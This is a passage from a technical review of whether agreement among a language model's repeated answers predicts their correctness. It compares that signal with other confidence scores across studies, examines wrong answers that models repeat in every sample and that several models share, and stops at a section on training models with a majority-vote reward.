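Lyu and colleagues also conclude that calibration improves with model size and when a model explains its reasoning before answering, and that instruction tuning makes it worse. The Brier score for agreement was 0.183 for Mistral-7B and 0.216 for its instruction-tuned version. But the Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95 scores 0.0475, while a flat confidence of 0.70, as in the earlier example, scores 0.21 despite being equally well calibrated. The improvements from size and explanation may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy. This could also explain why the result on explanations seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that reasoning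 first disrupts calibration in base models.

Farquhar and colleagues produced the main early result for free-text answers. They calculated semantic entropy from ten samples per question for six models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, search queries and word problems. The average AUROC was 0.790, and it stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

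The researchers extended the method to longer text by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three more times, and the program measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

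### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models give the same answer more often, which leaves less variation to measure. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers per question from several models on the US law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of 1,037 questions. Its majority answer was wrong on only ten questions, so at least 98.9% of its unanimous answers were right.

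The paper describes leading models' errors on this test as deterministic because, on a separate set of 77 questions, the few errors recurred in all five samples. But on the larger set, GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and the majority vote corrected 18 of them, so most of its first-answer errors did not recur in every sample.

High agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), what the paper calls its frontier model was wrong on 48% of answers with agreement of at least 0.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the models and tests, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and was lowest for the frontier model. The paper recommends using agreement as a rough signal for mid-tier models, whose samples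 still vary, and for deciding which questions deserve more samples. It advises against using a fixed agreement threshold to decide whether to trust an answer.

When most answers are unanimous, agreement is also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Its samples all agree on 85 of the 90 right answers and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, and the remaining questions all have the same lower level of agreement. The AUROC is then only 0.67, because most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer are ties.

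Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, used AUROC to measure how well the entropy of five samples at a temperature of 0.7 detected errors in four models. The AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. These estimates are imprecise because the test had only 130 prompts, and the 95% interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.51 to 0.77. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's low score to its high accuracy. Having few errors would explain the wide interval, but does not by itself lower the expected AUROC.

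The overall figures probably overstate how well agreement predicts correctness. Thirty of the prompts asked for output that met a rule, such as a list in a particular format. For these, the program checked whether each sample obeyed the rule and measured the entropy of the pass or fail results. A user would have to check the samples to calculate this entropy, and would then already know which ones were correct. AUROC was 0.96 on these prompts, but 0.68 on word problems and 0.66 on multiple-choice questions.

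### Comparison with other confidence scores

Three studies compared agreement or semantic entropy with other scores on the same questions. The first row of the table below comes from Farquhar and colleagues. The next two come from *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* by Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who drew ten samples from Google's PaLM and counted how many matched its answer at temperature 0. The last comes from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* by Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026). To have a model judge its own answer, the researchers showed it the answer with some alternatives, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True". All figures are AUROC.

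| Questions and models | Agreement or semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Model judges its own answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five datasets, sentence-length answers, six models | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.698 | not tested |
| Natural Questions (search queries), unambiguous only, PaLM | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.712 | not tested |
| TriviaQA, PaLM | 0.844 | 0.826 | 0.740 | not tested |
| Factual questions with one answer, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.584 |

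Agreement clearly beats stated confidence and does better than asking the model to judge its answer. On short factual answers, it performs about as well as token probabilities, which need only one sample. Its large advantage over token probabilities in the first row is for full sentences, where a low probability may reflect many possible wordings instead of doubt about the fact.

The score that discriminates better can be the less well calibrated one. On the unambiguous search queries, token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC, but agreement had a lower calibration error (0.103 compared with 0.141). With an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, token probabilities were better on both measures for these questions.

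These comparisons may not hold for reasoning models, whose token probabilities are harder to use. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread through its working, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it. The working has usually settled the answer by the time the model writes it.

Stated confidence is easier to obtain, but Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated it on SimpleQA. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average, and their reports did not vary enough with the difficulty of the question. Stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy in reasoning models, so it may become a better alternative to agreement. But the 2026 paper on commitment reports that, even in reasoning models, stated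 confidence is more closely linked to whether a model then answers or abstains than to whether it is right.

### How many samples are enough

The first few extra samples help most. In Cole and colleagues' experiments on unambiguous questions, AUROC rose from 0.789 with three samples to 0.811 with five, 0.826 with eight and 0.830 with ten. Lyu and colleagues found a clear improvement with three to five samples and little further gain after 15 to 20.

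Calibration error also fell as Cole and colleagues took more samples, from 0.155 with three to 0.103 with ten. Part of this drop may be statistical, because a few samples often agree by chance, which can make even a calibrated model look overconfident.

Five to ten samples are therefore enough to pick out doubtful answers, but not to give a precise probability, because the standard error of agreement can be 0.14 or more even with ten samples. Token use rises in proportion to the number of samples. Del and colleagues reported an upper limit of 60,000 tokens per sample for a reasoning model, and at that length, assessing one answer with ten samples would take 600,000 tokens.

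### Several correct answers and ambiguous questions

A model that knows a subject well can still give varied answers if a question has more than one correct answer. Wang, Ni and colleagues use the example of naming an over-the-counter drug for a headache. If 12 of 20 samples say ibuprofen, 6 say acetaminophen and 2 are wrong, 90% of the samples are right but agreement is 60%.

The researchers wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers to measure the effect. They kept the difficulty similar by using the same templates and changing details such as the range of years in which someone won an award. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

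| Correct answers | Accuracy | Average confidence from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Average confidence was close to accuracy on questions with one correct answer but 26 percentage points too low on questions with six. Confidence fell nearly three times as much for this model as for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

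Their remedy adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to its sampled answers, instead of looking only at the most common answer. This raised AUROC to 0.77 on the mixed questions. It works only when the provider reveals token probabilities, because the answers' shares of the samples always add up to 1 and so can't be used instead.

Ambiguous questions also produce varied answers. "Where is the World Cup going to be?" can be answered with the host country or the host cities. Annotators have judged over half the questions in one popular version of Natural Questions to be underspecified, so in many calibration results, some of the variation among answers comes from ambiguity.

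Cole and colleagues asked PaLM to write out an interpretation of each of these questions before answering, and counted an answer as correct if it fitted any accepted interpretation. Agreement across the final answers had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.731 for token probabilities. With the instruction-tuned model, a system that had to be right 80% of the time could answer 53% of the questions using agreement and 27% using token probabilities.

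Agreement is useful here, but a low value doesn't show whether the model doesn't know the answer or the user should ask a clearer question. When the researchers used their scores to predict which questions people had labelled ambiguous, the best score was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

### Wording, grouping and temperature

Repeating one prompt shows how much the answers vary for that wording only. A model might always give one answer to one wording of a question and always give another answer to a second wording. Each set of answers would agree perfectly, but at most one could be right if the question has a single correct answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that agreement on multiple-choice questions partly reflects the position of the options. If a model tends to choose option B by default, its samples will agree without reflecting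 any knowledge of the subject. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this bias.

However, varying the prompt will not expose every error. The same paper reports that confident errors often recur with different prompts, and that some also appeared in models from other companies in an exploratory check.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose testing how wording affects confidence by holding the answer constant, varying the prompt and measuring how much the confidence score changes. Most of the ten methods they tested were stable. They left out methods based on agreement because their framework compares the confidence given to different responses, so their results don't show how stable those methods are.

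How answers are grouped matters much more for some tasks than others. Arana and colleagues found no measurable advantage for semantic entropy over entropy calculated from extracted answers. This is unsurprising because their version of semantic entropy also matched answers exactly after converting them to a standard form, such as by treating 26 and 26.00 as equal. Cole and colleagues had a language model judge whether two short answers were equivalent, but this did not meaningfully improve calibration over matching the text while ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For sentences, however, Farquhar and colleagues found a large gain from comparing meanings.

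The studies above sampled at temperatures of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which makes their calibration results hard to compare. A calibrated model can look overconfident at the lower temperatures. At 0.4, which Lyu and colleagues used, the 70% to 30% split in the earlier example would become 89% to 11%. AUROC is less sensitive to temperature, but a calibration curve applies only at the temperature used to measure it.

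### Numbers and forecasts

Few studies compare the standard deviation of repeated numeric answers with the error on each question. The Fermi problems described earlier suggest that the standard deviation can be far smaller than the error. Variance made up only about 13% of the squared error on those problems, so the standard deviation was about 36% of the typical error (√0.13 ≈ 0.36). An interval based on that standard deviation would often miss the true value.

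Changes to a prompt can also increase spread while making predictions more accurate. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, asked eight models to predict people's ratings of films, recipes and books. Each prompt listed five of the person's past ratings, with or without their reviews. Including the reviews reduced the average error in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. But the standard deviation for each item tended to rise over six runs of the five open models. One possible reason is that a model with little information repeats a safe middling or typical score, while reviews give it more information to use.

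This result compares prompts and does not show whether the items with the greatest spread had the largest errors. The spread also depended on the settings. The researchers ran the Llama models at a temperature of 0.01, which removes nearly all random variation.

*Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (Gong and Castro Fernandez, 2025) provides better evidence on interval coverage. Gong and Castro Fernandez asked GPT-4o to predict 2,096 correlations between real-world variables, each a number from −1 to 1. Instead of drawing repeated samples, they calculated the distribution of possible answers from the model's token probabilities, which is roughly the distribution a very large number of samples would give. They then checked how often the observed correlation fell within a 95% interval.

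After light smoothing, the intervals contained the true value only 59.9% of the time. When the researchers asked the model to state a mean and standard deviation instead, coverage was 49.1%. The model gave the same standard deviation, 0.1, in 74% of cases.

Heavier smoothing raised coverage to 89.2%. The researchers chose the amount of smoothing by testing on 300 other correlations with known values, then applied the same amount to every prediction. The smoothing corrected the model's overconfidence on average, but did little to identify which predictions were least reliable. High coverage can also come from intervals too wide to be useful. Treating every value from −1 to 1 as equally likely gave 92.3% coverage, but its average error was 0.51, compared with 0.26 for the model's predictions.

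Evidence on forecasts of future events is even scarcer. Researchers must either wait for the outcomes or use past events, which may appear in the model's training data. So far, there is too little evidence to treat a narrow range of repeated forecasts as a prediction interval.

### Agents

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running code. To measure how much its runs vary, we have to repeat the whole task and decide when two runs count as the same. Comparing every action is too strict. If two runs had a 0.9 chance of matching at each of ten steps, independently of the other steps, their full sequences would match only 35% of the time, even if they always ended with the same result. Two runs can also both report success after changing different files, so comparing only the closing message is too lenient. For many tasks, it would be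 best to compare the final state of the files or database.

Some of the spread may also come from outside the model. A search tool can return different pages on different days, and another agent may behave unpredictably. Repetition also takes a lot of compute, since ten runs of a 50-step task require about 500 model calls. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be repeated harmlessly outside a test environment.

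*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining calibrated confidence estimates from each step does not guarantee a calibrated estimate for the whole run. Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and succeeds only if both are. The chance of success is 64% if errors are independent, 80% if they always occur in the same runs, and 60% if they never do. Confidence of 80% at each step is calibrated in all three cases.

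Lin and colleagues also tested how well four models judged their chances of success during tasks of up to 50 steps. Their stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. These experiments did not test agreement between repeated runs, and the researchers note that most work on uncertainty concerns single questions. The AUROC figures for question answering may therefore not apply to agents.

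### Applying an average to one answer

A calibration curve gives the accuracy of a group of answers, so applying it to one answer assumes that the question resembles those in the group. On the law test, unanimous answers from GPT-5 were right at least 99% of the time, while on GPQA, high-agreement answers from another model were right 52% of the time. If a test contained equal numbers of unanimous answers from two groups with 99% and 52% accuracy, the overall accuracy of those answers would be 75.5%, which is far too low for the first group and far too high for the second.

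A confidence score can also do well overall purely by telling easy questions from hard ones. Xia and colleagues showed this by simulating 100,000 questions, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ten answers to each. One confidence score gave every answer the success probability of its question, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same score. Its calibration error was still just 0.01, and its AUROC was 0.83, higher than most of the figures above.

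Agreement can rank the answers to a question by how often the model gives each one. If the model gives a wrong answer most often, that answer ranks first, no matter how well calibrated agreement is across the dataset.

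## Studies of wrong answers that models repeat

### Errors in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. They asked a model each question once at temperature 0 and, if the answer was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 outputs meant the same thing by the two-way entailment test described earlier, and inconsistent if any output differed.

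The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

These counts depend on the sampling settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.9 and the only alternative with probability 0.1. All fifteen samples would give the wrong answer 21% of the time at temperature 1, but 83% of the time at 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied across samples at temperature 1.

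### Why some detection scores are built in

Tan and colleagues next tested how well four kinds of detector separated right answers from wrong ones. For each of four models, they built two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent errors. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models and the two sources of questions.

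| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The poor result for semantic entropy is partly built into the test. The researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no spread, then measured how well spread could detect them. If every error has zero entropy, no right answer can have lower entropy, and the best it can do is tie, which AUROC counts as half. AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, or 0.45 if that share is 90%. Scores below 0.5 therefore follow from the selection and would occur even if agreement were a good guide overall.

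Two of the eight semantic entropy scores are slightly above 0.5, so a few of the selected errors must have shown some variation across the ten samples the researchers used to calculate entropy. The selection also helps semantic entropy on the inconsistent errors, because each of those had at least one output that differed.

The other rows are more informative because the researchers didn't use those scores to select the errors. All three detectors did worse on self-consistent errors, so the problem also affects methods that don't compare samples. The trained classifier still did fairly well, which suggests that a model's activations contain some information about correctness that its repeated answers don't.

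### The chance of error when all samples agree

Someone who sees a unanimous answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong. AUROC on a set of preselected errors can't tell them. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples agree | 600 | 40 | 6% |
| Samples differ | 200 | 160 | 44% |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 20% |

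Unanimity is useful here because it lowers the chance of error from 20% to 6%. But 40 of the 200 errors are unanimous, and no agreement threshold can remove them without also removing the 600 unanimous right answers. The 6% error rate matters to a user deciding whether to trust a unanimous answer. A developer who wants to know how many errors an agreement filter will miss needs the share of errors that are unanimous, which is also 20%.

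The share of errors that are self-consistent can rise as a model improves. Suppose a better model makes only 40 errors on which its samples differ, but still makes the 40 unanimous ones. Unanimous errors are now half of all errors. If the number of unanimous right answers has also grown from 600 to 860, the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong has fallen to 4.4%. Unanimous answers could therefore be more reliable in larger models despite the trend that Tan and colleagues found.

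One plausible reason for the trend is that when a model's answers vary, the right one is often already among them, so a modest improvement can make it the most common. A model that always gives the same wrong answer needs a larger improvement. However, a larger model may correct some repeated errors but consistently give a wrong answer to questions on which a smaller model's answers varied. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training as causes, but did not test either.

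### Financial and medical questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions from each of four financial sets: two levels of an exam for investment analysts, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They compared the answer to each question with the answers to three altered versions, rather than resampling one prompt. They used ten kinds of alteration, such as paraphrasing the question, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text.

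| Consistency score | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

High-consistency answers made up 90% of all answers but 60% of the errors, the figure the paper emphasizes. If consistency were unrelated to correctness, they would account for about 90% of the errors. Low-consistency answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as high-consistency ones. These rates are less precise than the large counts suggest, because they come from repeated tests of only 800 questions.

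Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stricter threshold would not help, because raising it from 0.5 to 1 only reduced highly consistent errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all answers. This is partly because their score is coarse. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of four answers to the maximum possible entropy, so it falls to 0.59 if one answer differs from the other three. A threshold of 0.8 therefore requires all four answers to match, and raising it to 1 changes nothing.

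They also report that 77.7% of the highly consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical across all versions of the question, and read this as a sign of stable wrong preferences. However, 942 is also the total number of highly consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets, and the other 271 equal the total in FinQA. The percentage therefore seems to reflect the mix of question formats more than how stable the models' answers were.

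The change most like resampling kept the question the same but varied the instructions for reasoning. With this change, 4.9% of GPT-5.5's answers and 5.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's were highly consistent errors, close to the overall rate of 5.2%.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B for each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level medical questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

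### Agreement on hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied the 198 four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the graduate-level GPQA test. Bahuguna drew at least 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and grouped the questions by how much the samples agreed.

| Agreement | Qwen: questions | Qwen: majority answer right | Llama: questions | Llama: majority answer right |
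|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's answers were more accurate in the top band, but almost half of those were still wrong. Llama's were slightly less accurate in the top band than in the others, though this difference could easily be chance. Llama's top band had only 35 questions, and the approximate 95% interval for its accuracy there is 14% to 44%. For Qwen's top band, the interval is about 40% to 65%.

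Llama's result is also weak evidence about agreement because the model barely beat guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows how guessing limits any confidence score on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. Llama's majority answers were right 31.3% of the time, which would mean it knew about 8% of the answers and guessed right on another 23%. Nearly three-quarters of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would have an AUROC of only about 0.63.

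Option order can strongly affect which answer a model repeats. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of 48 GPQA questions after the options changed order.

The table below compares how often answers with high agreement were wrong in different studies.

| Questions | Model | Agreement required | Share wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
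| Law school admission test | GPT-5 | All 5 samples | At most 1.1% | *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* |
| Financial questions | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Score of 0.8 across rewordings | 5.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| MedQA | Qwen3-8B | All 8 samples | 13.4% | Wang, Wang and Yang |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 75% of samples | 47.5% | Bahuguna |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 | 80% of 50 samples | 48% | *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* |
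| GPQA | Llama-3-8B | 75% of samples | 71.4% | Bahuguna |
| Expert-level medical questions | Qwen3-8B | All 8 samples | 79% | Wang, Wang and Yang |

This comparison is rough because the models and agreement thresholds differ. But the two rows for Qwen3-8B differ only in the questions, and the share of unanimous answers that were wrong rose from 13% to 79%.

### Using agreement to decide when to vote

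Bahuguna also compared a single sample with a majority vote over 64 samples. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen (95% interval 50% to 64%) and 65.7% for Llama (59% to 72%).

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it hurts on most questions, because a vote over many samples almost always returns the model's most likely answer. Imagine a test of ten questions. On six of them, the model is right in 20% of samples but usually gives one particular wrong answer, so voting lowers accuracy to about 0. On the other four, it is right in 60% of samples, so voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. Average accuracy rises from 36% to about 40%.

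The share of questions harmed mainly reflects the difficulty of the test. A vote of 64 samples can do harm only where it usually returns a wrong answer, and Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions. The share would be much lower on a test that the model mostly got right. It also counts a drop from 2% to 0 the same as Qwen's largest drop, which was 47 percentage points.

Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose that number and to measure accuracy. After a correction, the likely gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 percentage points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

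Bahuguna tested whether a rule based on agreement could achieve some of this gain without an answer key. The rule drew eight samples and returned the most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it took a vote of 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as always voting. None of the 22 versions Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better.

This rule is unlikely to help much. When six or more of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 samples will usually return the same answer, so stopping early rarely changes the result. When agreement is low, the vote goes ahead anyway. Avoiding the harm from voting would require detecting when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement can't show that.

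The rule did save samples, using an average of 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that stopping once a consensus had formed saved more, using an average of 20 samples instead of 50 with the same error rate. However, in the same paper, using low agreement to decide which questions to pass to a larger model gave at most 36% accuracy, compared with 40% from always using the mid-sized model.

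Token probabilities didn't help choose among Qwen's conflicting answers either. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the model still typically gave that sample's answer odds of at least 780 million to one over the nearest alternative. As with the reasoning models discussed earlier, Bahuguna's explanation is that the working had already determined the answer.

Bahuguna set the main predictions using 47 questions and confirmed them on the other 151, which makes the finding that voting harms most questions more credible. The evidence on the agreement rule is weaker. On those 151 questions, the rule achieved an estimated 0.8% of the possible improvement for Qwen, with a 95% interval from −89% to 68%.

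The study covers only two small models and one test. The first version, from August 2026, said that agreement and token entropy failed because confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna later withdrew this as an explanation for both and now treats the failure of agreement as an open problem. Attempts to include reasoning models failed because their long outputs made the experiment too expensive or left many test questions unanswered.

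### The effect of reasoning on repeated errors

Using open models allowed Althoubi to test reasoning models. Qwen3 models have a mode in which they reason at length before answering, and users can turn it off without changing the model. Althoubi drew eight samples per question in each mode from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, using five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

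For questions with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong samples gave the same answer. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on the mathematics test MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

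This seems to conflict with the earlier suggestion that wrong answers scatter more when a model reasons first. But the comparisons may not be equivalent, because a model can still write out some steps with its reasoning mode off. Althoubi's result may therefore reflect the effect of longer reasoning more than the effect of reasoning itself.

Reasoning also made errors less common, but harder for a vote to overcome. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of questions with reasoning off and 14% with it on. Voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 in both modes.

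Agreement still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well with reasoning on. Its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one, and on the other four tests it was 0.81 and 0.83. All four figures were slightly higher with reasoning off. Giving more weight to samples with higher confidence did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

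Althoubi proposes that agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiments because the models' errors were concentrated. This is at most part of the explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no such reasoning mode, and we would still need to know why their errors were concentrated. But the results suggest that reasoning models' errors could be harder to detect from agreement, even though these models make fewer errors.

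### Abstaining on unanimous answers

Before releasing a unanimous answer, a system can look for other evidence of whether it is correct. Wang, Wang and Yang tried two checks. One measures whether the conclusions of the eight explanations support each other, on the theory that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving the same reason for it. In the other, the model searches for documents that support a different answer, then answers the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt.

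The documents changed 14% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Right answers are more common, though, so at these rates the documents would change about 14 to 27 wrong answers and 21 to 36 right ones among the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA. A changed answer is therefore a reason to ask a person, but it doesn't show that the original was wrong.

Wang, Wang and Yang combined the two checks into a score and used questions with known answers to set a threshold. The resulting rule kept 55% of the unanimous answers, with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous answers. This is a modest reduction for withholding almost half the answers. They designed the method to keep the error rate below 15% with high probability, but the unfiltered answers already met that limit on this test. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble those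 used to set the threshold.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This measure is strict because it does not count questions on which Llama usually, but not always, gave the same wrong answer.

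They used this difference to improve their classifier. They gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another classifier on the second model's activations, and combined the two scores. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from a range of 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, larger second models helped most, but even models with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

Comparing the text of answers is easier because it doesn't require access to activations. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, took two samples from each of five models instead of ten from one. They measured how much a model's answers differed from the other models' answers, beyond how much the model's own answers differed from each other. Combining this measure with the variation among the model's own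 answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than that variation alone, with the same total number of samples.

Disagreement between models was most informative when the first model's own samples varied little. Hamidieh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier rule that uses a second model only when the first model's samples vary moderately. That rule saves effort, but it skips unanimous answers, where the first model's samples can't reveal an error.

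*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes running the first model's answer through a second model and flagging it as a possible error if the second model assigns its words a low probability. This check needs no labelled examples and no samples from the second model, but it does need the second model's token probabilities.

These checks help less when the models often make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example, 40 of 640 unanimous answers were wrong. Suppose a second model gives the same answer on 540 of the 600 right ones. If it repeats 4 of the 40 errors, only 0.7% of the answers both models agree on are wrong. If it repeats 24 of the errors, 4.3% are wrong, which is not much better than the original 6%.

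Many models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

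This 60% is consistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included those that the second model got right. For example, if a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions the first model got wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, it repeats 18% of the first model's errors.

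Recent models from different companies share errors too. On questions given to both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, Zhang and colleagues found 159 highly consistent errors that the models shared, about 3.5 times as many as expected if errors were independent. Some of this excess may arise because some questions are hard for every model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared the wrong options that models chose. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from how often each model chose each letter.

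Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

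A unanimous answer that is marked wrong may be right. On six of the 198 problems in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models agreed on an answer that didn't match the key. Two of these answers were correct but in a different format. In another case, the models gave the energy of a reaction per mole, while the key gave it per gram. Researchers should check the answer key before using unanimous errors to estimate how often agreement fails.

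## Training experiments that change agreement

Agreement can predict accuracy without causing it. Easy questions tend to produce samples that are both correct and alike, so agreement and accuracy would be correlated across a test even if making a model more consistent did nothing for its accuracy. Observing a fixed model can't rule this out, so researchers have trained models to give more consistent answers and measured whether accuracy also improved.

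### Majority vote as a reward

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program usually compares each sample with the known answer and rewards the samples that match. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the known answer with the model's own majority vote. Each training step had four parts:

1. Draw 16 questions and generate 32 samples for each.
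2. Extract the final answers and find the most common one for each question.
3. Give a sample a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model to make samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 20 of the 32 samples give the same answer. The average reward is 0.625, so each of those 20 samples earns 0.375 more than the average and each of the other 12 earns 0.625 less. The adjustment moves probability towards the common answer. If all 32 samples agree, they all earn the average reward, and training on the question no longer changes the model.

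The average reward for a question is simply its agreement, so this training raises agreement directly. No step uses an answer key.

### Accuracy rises, then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on held-out exams from two US school competitions, AIME and AMC. With each training set, single-sample accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. With two of the sets, the peak matched the one from training with true answers.

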